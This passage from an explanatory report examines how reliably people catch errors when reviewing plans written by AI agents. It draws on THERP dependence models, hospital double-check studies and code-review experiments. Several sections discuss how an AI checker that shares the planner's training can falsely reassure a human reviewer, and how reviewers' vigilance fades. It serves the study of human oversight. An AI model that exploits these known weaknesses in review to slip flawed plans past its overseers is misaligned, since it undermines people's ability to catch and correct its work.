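Yang and Park's analysis of what drives dependence partly supports the old guidelines. Actions on the same area of the display were more dependent, but sharing a page of the procedure made no significant difference. Unexpectedly, dependence was higher when two actions called for different kinds of thinking. They suggest that such actions may be successive phases of one task, such as diagnosing a problem and responding to it.

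Another objection is that THERP cannot represent negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives the example of an operator who fails to start one pump and is then more likely to start the second. Reviewers with complementary knowledge could also show negative dependence. Suppose half the errors in a set of plans are technical and half concern the business. An engineer misses 2% of the technical errors and 18% of the business errors, and an accountant does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36% (0.02 × 0.18), which is well below the 1% for independent reviewers and lower than THERP's formulas allow.

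Swain and Guttmann recognised that rivalry between colleagues could cause negative dependence, but left such dependence out because they thought it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant. In their procedure for the NRC, Bell and Swain tell analysts who do find negative dependence to estimate it another way. Leaving it out is reasonable for control rooms, where crews share training and procedures, but harder to justify for plan review, where an organisation can choose its reviewers.

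Herberger and Boring also show that the formulas can break the laws of probability when two error rates differ. Suppose the owner misses 100 errors out of 1,000 and a specialist misses ten. The specialist cannot have missed more than ten of the owner's 100, yet the high-dependence formula gives about 50. The higher figure is partly defensible because *k* is the specialist's miss rate when working alone, and a specialist who trusts the owner's approval and skims the plan may well miss more. But this reasoning fails when the cause is shared ignorance, since the ten already include errors missed through gaps in the specialist's knowledge. The conflict doesn't arise for two equally good reviewers, as in the table above.

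Their replacement starts from the largest overlap between misses that probability allows. High dependence is halfway between that limit and independence, the next level is halfway between high dependence and independence, and low dependence is halfway between that level and independence. Negative dependence has matching levels. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would both miss 5.5%, 3.3% or 2.1% at the high, middle and low levels, compared with 5.5%, 2.3% and 1.45% under THERP. This fixes the mathematics, but the spacing of the levels is still a choice.

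### Floors and newer methods

Analysts have also debated whether any chain of people can be as reliable as multiplying their individual miss rates suggests. NRC guidance recommends against putting the combined probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence below about 0.00001 without a justification, because a random event such as a heart attack could defeat every safeguard at once. Five independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would reach that figure.

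Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, give arguments for and against setting a floor on the joint probability of human errors. A floor keeps dangerous sequences visible when an analyst has wrongly assumed that errors are independent, and it allows for causes that no method models, such as a poor safety culture. But a floor can also count one cause twice. If the same heart attack causes two sequences, each with a floor of 0.00001, the total should be 0.00001, but adding the floors gives 0.00002. A floor also gives the same score to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five, and doesn't show the plant what to improve. Presley and colleagues think the original figure may have been meant as a prompt to look again for overlooked dependence, which seems the most sensible use of it.

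In the NRC's newer method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), the analyst identifies the reasons for the dependence. The analyst first looks for five possible links between two failures: shared functions or systems, shared location, shared personnel, shared procedures, or closeness in time. The next step is to work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action. It may make the situation harder, leave people with the same wrong idea, or use up staff or equipment that the second action needs. For a quick estimate, the analyst gives each applicable factor a probability and combines these with the error rate for the second action alone. With one factor, the arithmetic is identical to *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, but the analyst has to specify what *a* consists of. The method still gives no credit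 for an earlier success, and it covers only increases in the chance of failure.

The Electric Power Research Institute's 2025 method goes further in this direction. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how the analyst groups actions that one credible cause could defeat together and writes a short account of how that would happen. A change of shift, a different goal or a success in between are reasons to treat actions as independent. The method keeps a floor for causes the analyst hasn't thought of. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of the technical basis for the grouping.

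Such an account is easy to write for the database plan. Neither reader has moved a database, the plan looks complete, and nothing in it would remind them of backups. The account also suggests asking someone who has done such a move before, which choosing "high" from a list of five levels would not have done.

### Two people reading one persuasive plan

THERP's guidelines predate AI plans, so applying its dependence levels to reviewers of those plans is an inference. Two colleagues with similar training who read the same plan and the same explanation from the agent on the same afternoon seem close to the high dependence level. Dependence increases further when the agent gives a fluent reason for each step, because an argument that satisfied the first reader is likely to satisfy the second, much as the same person misreads the ambiguous tax instruction twice.

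The level of dependence should differ between errors, however. If both readers compare step 5 with the original request, they have a source outside the plan, so low dependence is a reasonable assumption. If each reader misses the wrong year 10% of the time, both would miss it 1.45% of the time. The missing backup takes domain knowledge to see, and a miss rate of 30% per reader is within the range suggested earlier for such errors. At high dependence, adding a second reader would lower the miss rate from 30% to 19.5%, which is still worthwhile, but an independent second reader would lower it to 9%.

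The conditions for independence suggest a better arrangement, in which the second reader gets the request before the plan, lists the steps the job should include, and only then compares that list with the plan. This reader would not know whether the first had approved the plan, and would ideally have a different background. That this would reduce the dependence between the two readers to a low level is also an inference.

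### Reading a plan after an AI checker

Some of the same reasoning applies when a second copy of the planner's model checks the plan and a person then reads the plan and the checker's report. This is a larger extrapolation, because Swain and Guttmann had only people in mind. This case involves two dependences, one between the planner and the checker and one between the checker and the person.

Starting the checker in a fresh session hides the planner's earlier reasoning from it, much as DOE separates a verifier from an operator. Time apart lets a person forget earlier arithmetic, but separating two copies of a model doesn't change the training they share. If that training leads the model to leave backups out of its plans, it may also lead the model to accept plans without them. The checker is more independent when it can obtain new evidence, for instance by counting the orders on the old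 server.

Suppose the checker misses 10% of errors in plans from unrelated systems, and high dependence raises this to 55% for plans from its own model. The person also misses 10% when reading alone, but relaxes after reading a report that found no problems. At high dependence, the person then misses 55% of the errors the checker missed. Together they miss 30% of all errors (0.55 × 0.55), more than the person would miss without the checker. THERP's formulas can't normally produce this result for a second reviewer. It happens here because the checker's false reassurance makes the person worse at finding errors. If the person instead reads the plan and writes down any objections before opening the report, low dependence is more plausible and the combined miss rate falls to 8%.

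## Double-checking measured in hospitals and workshops

Hospitals supply most of the field data on second checkers, because nurses have spent decades checking the medicines other nurses are about to give. Like an AI plan, giving a drug involves several steps, and a mistake in any of them can harm the patient. Researchers have watched thousands of these checks on wards and planted errors in simulated ones, so some of THERP's estimates can be compared with measurements.

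### What a medication check involves

To give a drug, a nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose, prepares it and takes it to the patient. Many hospitals teach nurses to check the "five rights": the right drug, dose, route, time and patient. In a double check, a second nurse checks the same five points before the patient receives the drug.

In an independent check, the second nurse starts from the prescription and works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for instance by holding up a syringe and saying that it contains five units of insulin. The second nurse then expects to see five units and may overlook a different amount. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential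 and three-quarters preferred to check together.

### Double checks on real wards

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know how it had been checked compared the dose with the patient's records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 (1.0%) got one. Another 92.5% got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none.

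Double-checking made no detectable difference for these doses. At least one error occurred in 41% of the doses that two nurses had checked and in 42% of the others. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Even at the favourable end of that interval, double-checking would have prevented only about a quarter of the faulty doses.

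The reviewer counted errors in the doses that patients received, so the data don't include errors that the second nurse caught and corrected. None of these figures therefore measures the share of errors that the second nurse caught.

The results were better where policy left the choice to the nurse. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, which suggests that they asked when they were unsure. A colleague may also pay more attention to a real question than to a routine request. However, nurses double-checked more when they weren't doing other tasks at the same time. The analysis adjusted for this, but calm moments on a ward probably differ from busy ones in other ways.

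Each double check averaged 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, which helps explain why nurses take shortcuts. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, describes primed checks as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A shop owner could easily reason the same way about a weekly plan that ran without trouble last time.

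Other field studies leave it uncertain whether double checks help. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One linked double checks to significantly fewer errors, one found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rules. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends double checks in selected cases. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an evaluation that followed 4,417 children over 40 months found no increase in errors or deaths after double checks for high-risk drugs stopped being mandatory. If most of those checks were primed, as in Sydney, dropping them removed little protection.

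Jones, Franklin and colleagues (2021) pooled three randomised trials for a cost model in *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines*, and estimated that 77.5% of errors still reach the patient when a second nurse is supposed to check. Double-checking would therefore stop about 22% of errors, which may be an overestimate. In one of the trials, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for errors in the medical records of the single-check group. Koyama and colleagues judge that this probably favoured double-checking, because people under-report their own errors.

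### Detection rates with planted errors

Simulations can directly measure how often checkers catch errors. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient, and planted a wrong vial and a wrong dose. With a double check, all the pairs noticed the wrong vial and 33% noticed the wrong dose. With a single check, 54% noticed the wrong vial and 9% noticed the wrong dose.

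Those gains are suspiciously large. Two nurses working independently, each with the single-check miss rates, would find 79% of wrong vials and 17% of wrong doses, and the double-check group found more of both. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the result for doses rests on seven of 21 pairs against two of 22 nurses checking alone. The double-check group also gave a different drug, insulin, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the rules are. A second nurse could also do harm, since some falsely reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

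*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a larger and better-controlled trial. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs and gave sets of drugs using single checking and independent double checking, in random order. Across 640 chances to detect an error, nurses found 66.3% of the errors when one checked alone and 77.7% when two checked independently.

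If the two checks had been completely independent, the rate would have been 89%. THERP's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5% from the single-check rate, almost exactly the measured 77.7%. A match this close is partly luck, since each measured rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The effect of double-checking also differed greatly with nurses' experience. Among those with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2% with a single check to 82.5% with a double check. Among less experienced nurses, it went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop small enough to be chance, so the second check brought no measurable benefit. Part of the reason seems to be social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. The less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair, so if they found 73% alone,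 they found about 58% as first checkers. A first reviewer who knows that someone else will check may therefore be less careful, which adds to the problems of shared blind spots and the second reviewer's trust in the first.

The *Handbook*'s values look optimistic next to these measurements. Nurses checking alone missed 34% of errors, more than three times THERP's 10% for a routine check with written materials, though within its wide range. Adding a second nurse reduced the misses to 22%, about two-thirds of the single-nurse rate, whereas THERP's flat value for a second checker would have halved them.

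Detection rates can be much higher in some settings. ISMP lists two pharmacy studies in which double checks found 95% of errors, and an anaesthesia study in which they found 58%. It uses the 95% rate to argue that a double check can cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. At the nursing trial's detection rate of 77.7%, the same check would cut it only to 2.2%.

### Skipped checks and overlooked errors

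A check can fail because the checker never looks at the faulty item, or looks at it and doesn't notice the error. Better training or clearer presentation may help people notice errors in the items they look at, but does not help with items they skip.

Hospital staff often skipped parts of a double check in *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 86 pairs of doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants at a hospital in Lausanne to give morphine to a mannequin. The department required an independent double check for every opioid. Assessors scored seven parts of that check: the five rights (patient, drug, dose, time and route), use of the original prescription and drug, and speaking clearly aloud. The median pair did one of the seven. Of all the pairs, 48% double-checked the dose, 24% the patient's identity, 12% the time and 9% the route.

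The pairs still noticed many of the planted errors, because they could also spot them while preparing the drug. About 60% of pairs noticed that the patient's wristband did not match the record, 63% that the drug had expired, and 55% that the patient had a recorded allergy to opioids. Pairs of doctors noticed the allergy more often than pairs of nurses did (75% against 47%), but noticed the expiry date less often (46% against 69%). A doctor and a nurse together might well have done better than either.

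For *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues filmed 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses treating a mannequin as a critically ill infant. Errors reached the patient in 52 of 180 doses. In the worst error, the team injected 320 mg of a sedative instead of 32 mg, after a nurse read the dose of another drug from the line above. In 29 cases the team had made the error before the double check, so the check could have stopped it. The nurses checked the faulty step and accepted it in 14 of those cases, and the check presumably left that step out in the other 15.

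Appelbaum and colleagues counted an error only once the patient had received the drug, so the 29 errors exclude any that the nurses caught in time. The useful result is the nearly even split between errors where nurses skipped the check and errors they overlooked while checking.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses carry out the checks that hospitals require. In one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time. They double-checked dose calculations, the step that takes the most mental effort, only 30% of the time, the lowest rate of any step.

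The chance of catching an error is the chance that the checker looks at the item, multiplied by the chance that a checker who looks will notice. The table combines the British hospital's figures for its four least-checked steps with two assumed chances of noticing:

| Step | How often nurses double-checked it | Errors caught if checkers notice 70% | Errors caught if checkers notice 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
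| Calculating the dose | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| Labelling the flush syringe | 67% | 47% | 60% |
| Setting the injection rate | 71% | 50% | 64% |
| Giving the drug to the patient | 83% | 58% | 75% |

For dose calculations, a far more observant checker would raise the share of errors caught only from 21% to 27%. Getting nurses to do the check 90% of the time would raise it to 63%, even if they noticed errors no better than they do now. These estimates assume that nurses skip the check equally often for wrong and correct calculations. If they mostly skip it for easy calculations, fewer errors get through because of skipped checks, and some nurses in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed said they were more likely to ask for help with difficult ones.

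The same arithmetic shows why the pooled estimate by Jones and colleagues is hard to use. They acknowledge that it combines the chance that a nurse completes the check with the chance that the check finds the error. If nurses completed 90% of the checks, each completed check would stop 25% of errors. If they completed only half, each completed check would stop 45%. A hospital would need to know which is true before choosing between better training and more staff.

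Nurses mostly give practical reasons for skipping checks. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey of 48 nurses in which 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and heavy workload, and 65% named having no second nurse available. Nurses also skip checks when they know the drug well or trust the colleague who prepared it. Junior nurses can be reluctant to challenge senior ones.

### Errors that look almost right

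An experiment at Sandia shows how much detection depends on the kind of error. Fosshage's *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance* tested concurrent dual verification, a method recommended by DOE in which one person watches another work. An assembler built two toy-brick models in front of each of 24 observers and deliberately put seven faults in each model. None of the observers did quality checks in their normal job. They found 208 of 333 faults, or 62%, and only one observer found every fault they were shown.

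| Fault | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Right pieces in the wrong arrangement | A long and a short brick swapped | 99% |
| Right piece in the wrong place or direction | A window installed backwards | 79% |
| Wrong piece, no markings | Two narrow bricks instead of one wide one | 70% |
| Wrong markings | A patterned yellow brick instead of a plain one | 31% |

Six of the faults involved markings, and Fosshage had designed one of those to be noticed. Excluding that one, the observers found only 20% of the wrong markings. A single detection rate for this task would therefore reflect the mix of faults more than the observers' ability.

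The wrong year in step 5 of the database plan is like a brick with the wrong markings, because each has the right form and is in the right place, with only a small detail wrong. The comparison is less useful for steps 9 and 10, because swapped steps, unlike swapped bricks, don't look wrong at a glance.

Each observer had a checklist for one of the two models. Fosshage planned the experiment assuming the checklist would raise detection from 50% to 90%, but its effect was limited. The checklist gave general instructions to look for the wrong size, colour or markings. A more specific checklist worked much better in a simulation that ISMP cites. Nurses doing a second check found 15% of patient identity errors with a checklist that did not mention the patient's identifiers and 80% with one that did. For the database move, "compare the start date with the request" should therefore work better than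 "look for wrong details", although whoever writes the list has to guess which details might be wrong.

### What carries over to AI plans

The 66% of errors that single nurses found is a better starting point than THERP's 90% for details that the owner can compare with the request, such as the year in step 5, because it comes from people looking for planted errors. It may still be too high for a long plan. A plan of thirty steps may contain a hundred details, most of them new to the reader, whereas a drug check covers a handful of points that nurses have practised many times. The trial also planted more than one error for every two doses, and people find rare errors less reliably.

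Medication studies offer less guidance on missing steps, since the prescription usually contains the right answer. The closest case is the opioid allergy in Lausanne, where the prescription looked correct and staff had to find the problem elsewhere in the record. But the record stated the allergy outright, so an inexperienced owner is likely to do worse on the missing backup than the nursing pairs did on the allergy (47%).

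Priming is a bigger problem for plan review than for drug checks. A second nurse can work out the dose before looking at the syringe, but a person who opens an AI plan sees the agent's answer first. This makes their review a primed check, the kind that made no detectable difference in Sydney. Owners probably trust an agent less than nurses trust their colleagues, which should help, but that advantage may fade after a run of good plans.

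An approved AI plan, like a second signature on a drug chart, doesn't show which items the person checked. An organisation that only counts approvals therefore won't know whether its reviewers are skipping steps or reading them and missing the errors.

In a Dutch study that Zhao and colleagues describe, hospital barcode systems completed five of the seven checking steps by comparing the scanned drug and patient with the electronic record. Software could similarly compare the dates and amounts in a plan with the request, which would give the owner more time to check the order of the steps and look for omissions.

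## How length, pace and rare errors affect inspection

An AI plan can run to fifty steps, while a nurse checking a drug has five points to cover. Reviewers could miss more errors in longer plans because they have more chances to overlook something. If they have only ten minutes for the review, they also have less time for each step. Their attention may fade as they read, and later steps may get less care than earlier ones.

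Length alone increases the number of errors a reviewer misses, but not the share. A reviewer who finds 70% of errors misses 3 of 10 in one plan and 15 of 50 in a longer one. Reviewers find a smaller share when they rush, when their attention fades, or when errors appear late in the plan. These problems need different remedies, since a hurried reviewer needs more time and a tired one needs a break. Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before a project adopts them.

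### Large and small code changes

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review three changes to a text editor. The researchers had planted most of the defects in those changes.

| Change | Lines shown | Separate parts | Defects | Defects that require combining parts |
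|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Large A | 490 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| Large B | 233 | 21 | 10 | 3 |

Reviewers were significantly better at finding defects in the small change. The formal test used only one type of defect, to avoid comparing easy defects with hard ones. In this type, one piece of code calls another with two values in the wrong order.

The experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. Everyone reviewed the small change first, while they were fresh, and the large changes were more complicated as well as longer. But reviewers had not seen any of the editor's code before the small change, which should have made that change harder to review.

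### Why defects per line can mislead

Researchers studying real projects seldom know how many defects the code contained, so they often report defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Suppose that small changes contain 20 defects per 1,000 lines and large ones contain 10, because large changes include long stretches of simple or relocated code. Reviewers who find 70% of the defects in both will report densities of 14 and 7, so the reported density halves even though the detection rate stays the same.

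Raw defect counts can make reviews of larger changes look more effective than they are. Baum and colleagues discuss an analysis of open-source projects in which reviewers found more defects in larger changes. They suggest that larger changes contained so many more defects that the count rose even though reviewers found a smaller share of them.

The best-known advice on review size comes from a study at Cisco in which nobody knew how many defects the reviewers had missed. According to CM Crossroads, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines over ten months. Smart Bear ran the study and sells the review software that Cisco used, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. According to Mike Conley's blog, the software's defect records were not reliable enough, so Smart Bear counted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. A defect was any change to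 the code that would not have happened without the review.

Many guides nevertheless treat the result as a limit on human ability. *Modern Code Review*, on Tobias Duerschmid's website, warns that effectiveness drops sharply beyond 200 to 400 lines. It also cites a study of 212,687 code changes in which 66% to 75% of all defects were detected in changes of that size. If this means most of the detected defects came from such changes, it shows where reviewers found defects but not what share they missed.

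### Reading faster

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) gives a better estimate of how many defects there were to find. It analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people review their own work and log every defect. Defects found later, in testing for example, count as ones the review missed. Review speed predicted the share of defects removed, even after the analysis allowed for the developer's ability and other factors. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

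These developers chose their own pace, and some may have read quickly because the code looked simple. They were also checking their own work, unlike the reader of an AI plan. Dr. Dobb's reports that the Cisco study also linked slower reading to better results, with the best at about 300 lines an hour or less. But according to Mike Conley's blog, Cisco reviewers took widely varying times over the same code, and the study found no clear explanation for their speed.

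A simple model from search theory shows how haste could produce a steep decline. The chance of finding an error is 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *t* is the time spent on a step and *τ* is larger for errors that are harder to see. Suppose the shop owner spends five minutes on every plan. In a plan of 12 steps, that allows 25 seconds per step, and the owner finds 70% of the errors. The detection rate falls to 45% with 24 steps, at 12.5 seconds each, and to 25% with 50 steps, at six seconds each. If the owner instead kept to 25 seconds per step, the longest plan would take 21 minutes and the detection rate would stay at 70%. These numbers are illustrative, but much of the apparent effect of length may come from a fixed amount of reading time.

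### Errors near the end

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a file's position while keeping length constant. They asked 106 developers to review a change to five files of similar size. Two files each contained a planted bug, one at the top of the list and one at the bottom, and roughly half of the developers saw the two swapped.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
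|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that leaves out one membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command, so that the program runs on into the next case | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the first bug were 64% lower when it was in last place. Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, so this is the same result as the fall from 61% to 36%.

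Haste may explain part of the position effect. On average, the first file was visible on the developers' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Few developers noticed the effect, and 73% said that position had not influenced whether they found the discount bug.

The pattern also appears in real projects. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for review) and found that files listed later received fewer comments. This remained true after they allowed for the size of the change and for test files, which tend to come last alphabetically and attract fewer comments anyway.

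Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They treated a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, a very small effect (d = 0.044). The measure is rough, because a word such as "fix" or "error" in the description was enough to label a change as a bug fix. Errors in that labelling could hide a larger effect.

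The share of missed bugs did not rise or fall steadily with the number of files. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. Readers' attention can hardly explain the high share for the smallest changes, so the kinds of change probably differed too. The effect on comments is easier to interpret. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more would lower them by about 60%.

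### Attention over time

In an experiment from 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and just over 25% in each half-hour after that.

A plan is easier to monitor than Mackworth's pointer because it stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the signals in experiments like Mackworth's, which soon disappear, with a medical image, which remains until the reader moves on. Someone whose mind wanders while reading a plan can go back if they notice the lapse.

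Dr. Dobb's reports that code reviewers' effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour in the Cisco study. This is weak evidence of tiredness, because reviewers tend to find the obvious defects first and so would find fewer per minute over time even if they stayed equally alert. Reading one AI plan usually takes minutes, so fatigue is probably a bigger risk for someone who approves plans all day than for the owner reading about the database move.

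### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to overlook a second abnormality after finding one. Fregnan and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment (p = 0.888). Of the 52 developers who found the discount bug, 26 (50%) also found the missing command, compared with 24 (44%) of the 54 who missed the bug.

These figures also test the assumption that a reader finds each error independently of the others. If that were exactly true, 23% of the developers would have found both bugs, and 25% did. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of finding one bug on finding the other. Careful readers are also likely to find both bugs, which could hide a tendency in others to stop early.

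Reviewers may be more likely to stop early when checking a plan than when checking code, because one error is enough to send a plan back. An owner who spots the wrong year in step 5 may return the plan at once and never get to the swapped steps 9 and 10.

### Conflicts between steps

To find a conflict, a reader has to compare steps with each other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of steps. A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 steps have 45 pairs, the 12 steps of the database move have 66, and 50 steps have 1,225. At 10 seconds per pair, checking them all would take seven and a half minutes for 10 steps and almost three and a half hours for 50.

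Nobody compares every pair of steps in a plan, and most pairs are unrelated. Dividing the work into independent blocks also reduces the number of pairs to check. Five blocks of ten steps have 225 pairs within the blocks, and the other 1,000 pairs matter only if the blocks affect one another. But the reader has to know that the blocks are independent. In the database move, the deletion in step 9 affects the comparison in step 10 because both steps use the old server, and a reader can easily forget that connection in a longer plan.

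The experiment by Baum and colleagues fits this account. Reviewers can find the defect in its formal test only by comparing two parts of the code, and the three code changes in the experiment have 3, 105 and 210 pairs of parts. The experiment also measured 45 participants' working memory, which is how much a person can hold in mind while doing something else. Working memory was moderately associated with finding defects that require combining parts and had almost no association with finding other defects. A good working memory should therefore help people more with finding conflicts between a plan's steps than with finding a wrong date.

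### When errors become rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by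 all six. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists seem unlikely to have tried harder in an experiment than with apparently real patients. The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so the low miss rate there is also evidence that accuracy need not collapse after an hour.

Researchers usually explain the effect as a change in the reader's threshold, the level of suspicion at which they reject a plan. Flawed plans tend to raise more suspicion than sound ones, though not always. When errors are rare, the reader needs more evidence before objecting, so they miss more flawed plans and raise fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones, can stay the same.

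Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift in the threshold (g = −1.80, where 0.8 in either direction conventionally counts as large) but no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller. Caruso and colleagues also describe a second threshold, which is how long people search before deciding that nothing is there.

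The mammography results suggest that a shift in the first threshold explains only part of the rise in misses from 12% to 30%. False alarms fell from 27% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the standard statistical model, a threshold shift that produced this fall would have raised misses to about 17%. The rest of the rise may come from shorter searches, differences between the clinic and the laboratory, or chance.

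Rarity does not always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity even in novices, perhaps because the task was easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their last response. An undo button might therefore help someone who clicks "approve" too quickly, but not someone who never saw the error.

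How often each kind of error occurs also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches wrong dates could still often miss a kind of error that almost never comes up.

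Better agents will still mean that fewer bad plans get past reviewers, even if reviewers become less vigilant. If Wolfe's figures applied to plans, reviewers would miss 35 flawed plans when 500 in 1,000 were flawed, and three when only 10 were. Flawed plans would be 50 times rarer, but missed ones only about 12 times rarer. Reviewers would also have to read about 143 plans for each flawed one they caught, compared with about two before. In tests of 2025 models by Sun and colleagues, a quarter to a third of plans were flawed, which is closer to the first case, where reviewers catch a larger share of the flawed plans.

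Feedback may speed up the change. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted their thresholds more when they learned after every decision whether they had been right. An owner whose approved plans keep running smoothly gets similar feedback, but it can be wrong. A plan without a backup usually works, so an owner who didn't notice the missing backup will often conclude that approving the plan was correct.

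According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Only short periods in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

### Tests with AI-written code

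Experiments with AI-written code have begun to measure how well people detect errors, but they have not yet varied the code's length. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people looked for planted errors in three short pieces of code. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with an AI model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They also raised more false alarms in the unseen code, where 12.7% of the places they marked contained no planted error, compared with 2.4% in code they had written themselves.

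Someone reading an agent's plan for the first time is in much the same position as the participants, who checked code they had not seen before. An AI model had written the code for two of the three tasks. The participants knew the code contained errors and decided for themselves when to stop. On average, they stopped after about four minutes and had missed a third of the errors.

Believing that an AI produced a piece of work does not necessarily make people skim it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read code written by humans, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but did not scan it more closely. The experiment did not measure whether the extra time helped them find errors.

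Records from software projects show an effect of size on acceptance, but not on detection. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes two 2026 studies in which projects accepted larger agent-written changes less often, and one of the studies found this for every agent it covered. A reviewer might refuse a large change after finding a fault in it, or because it is too long to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 69.9% of 9,616 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such studies offer limited insight into how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes.

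### The shape of the decline

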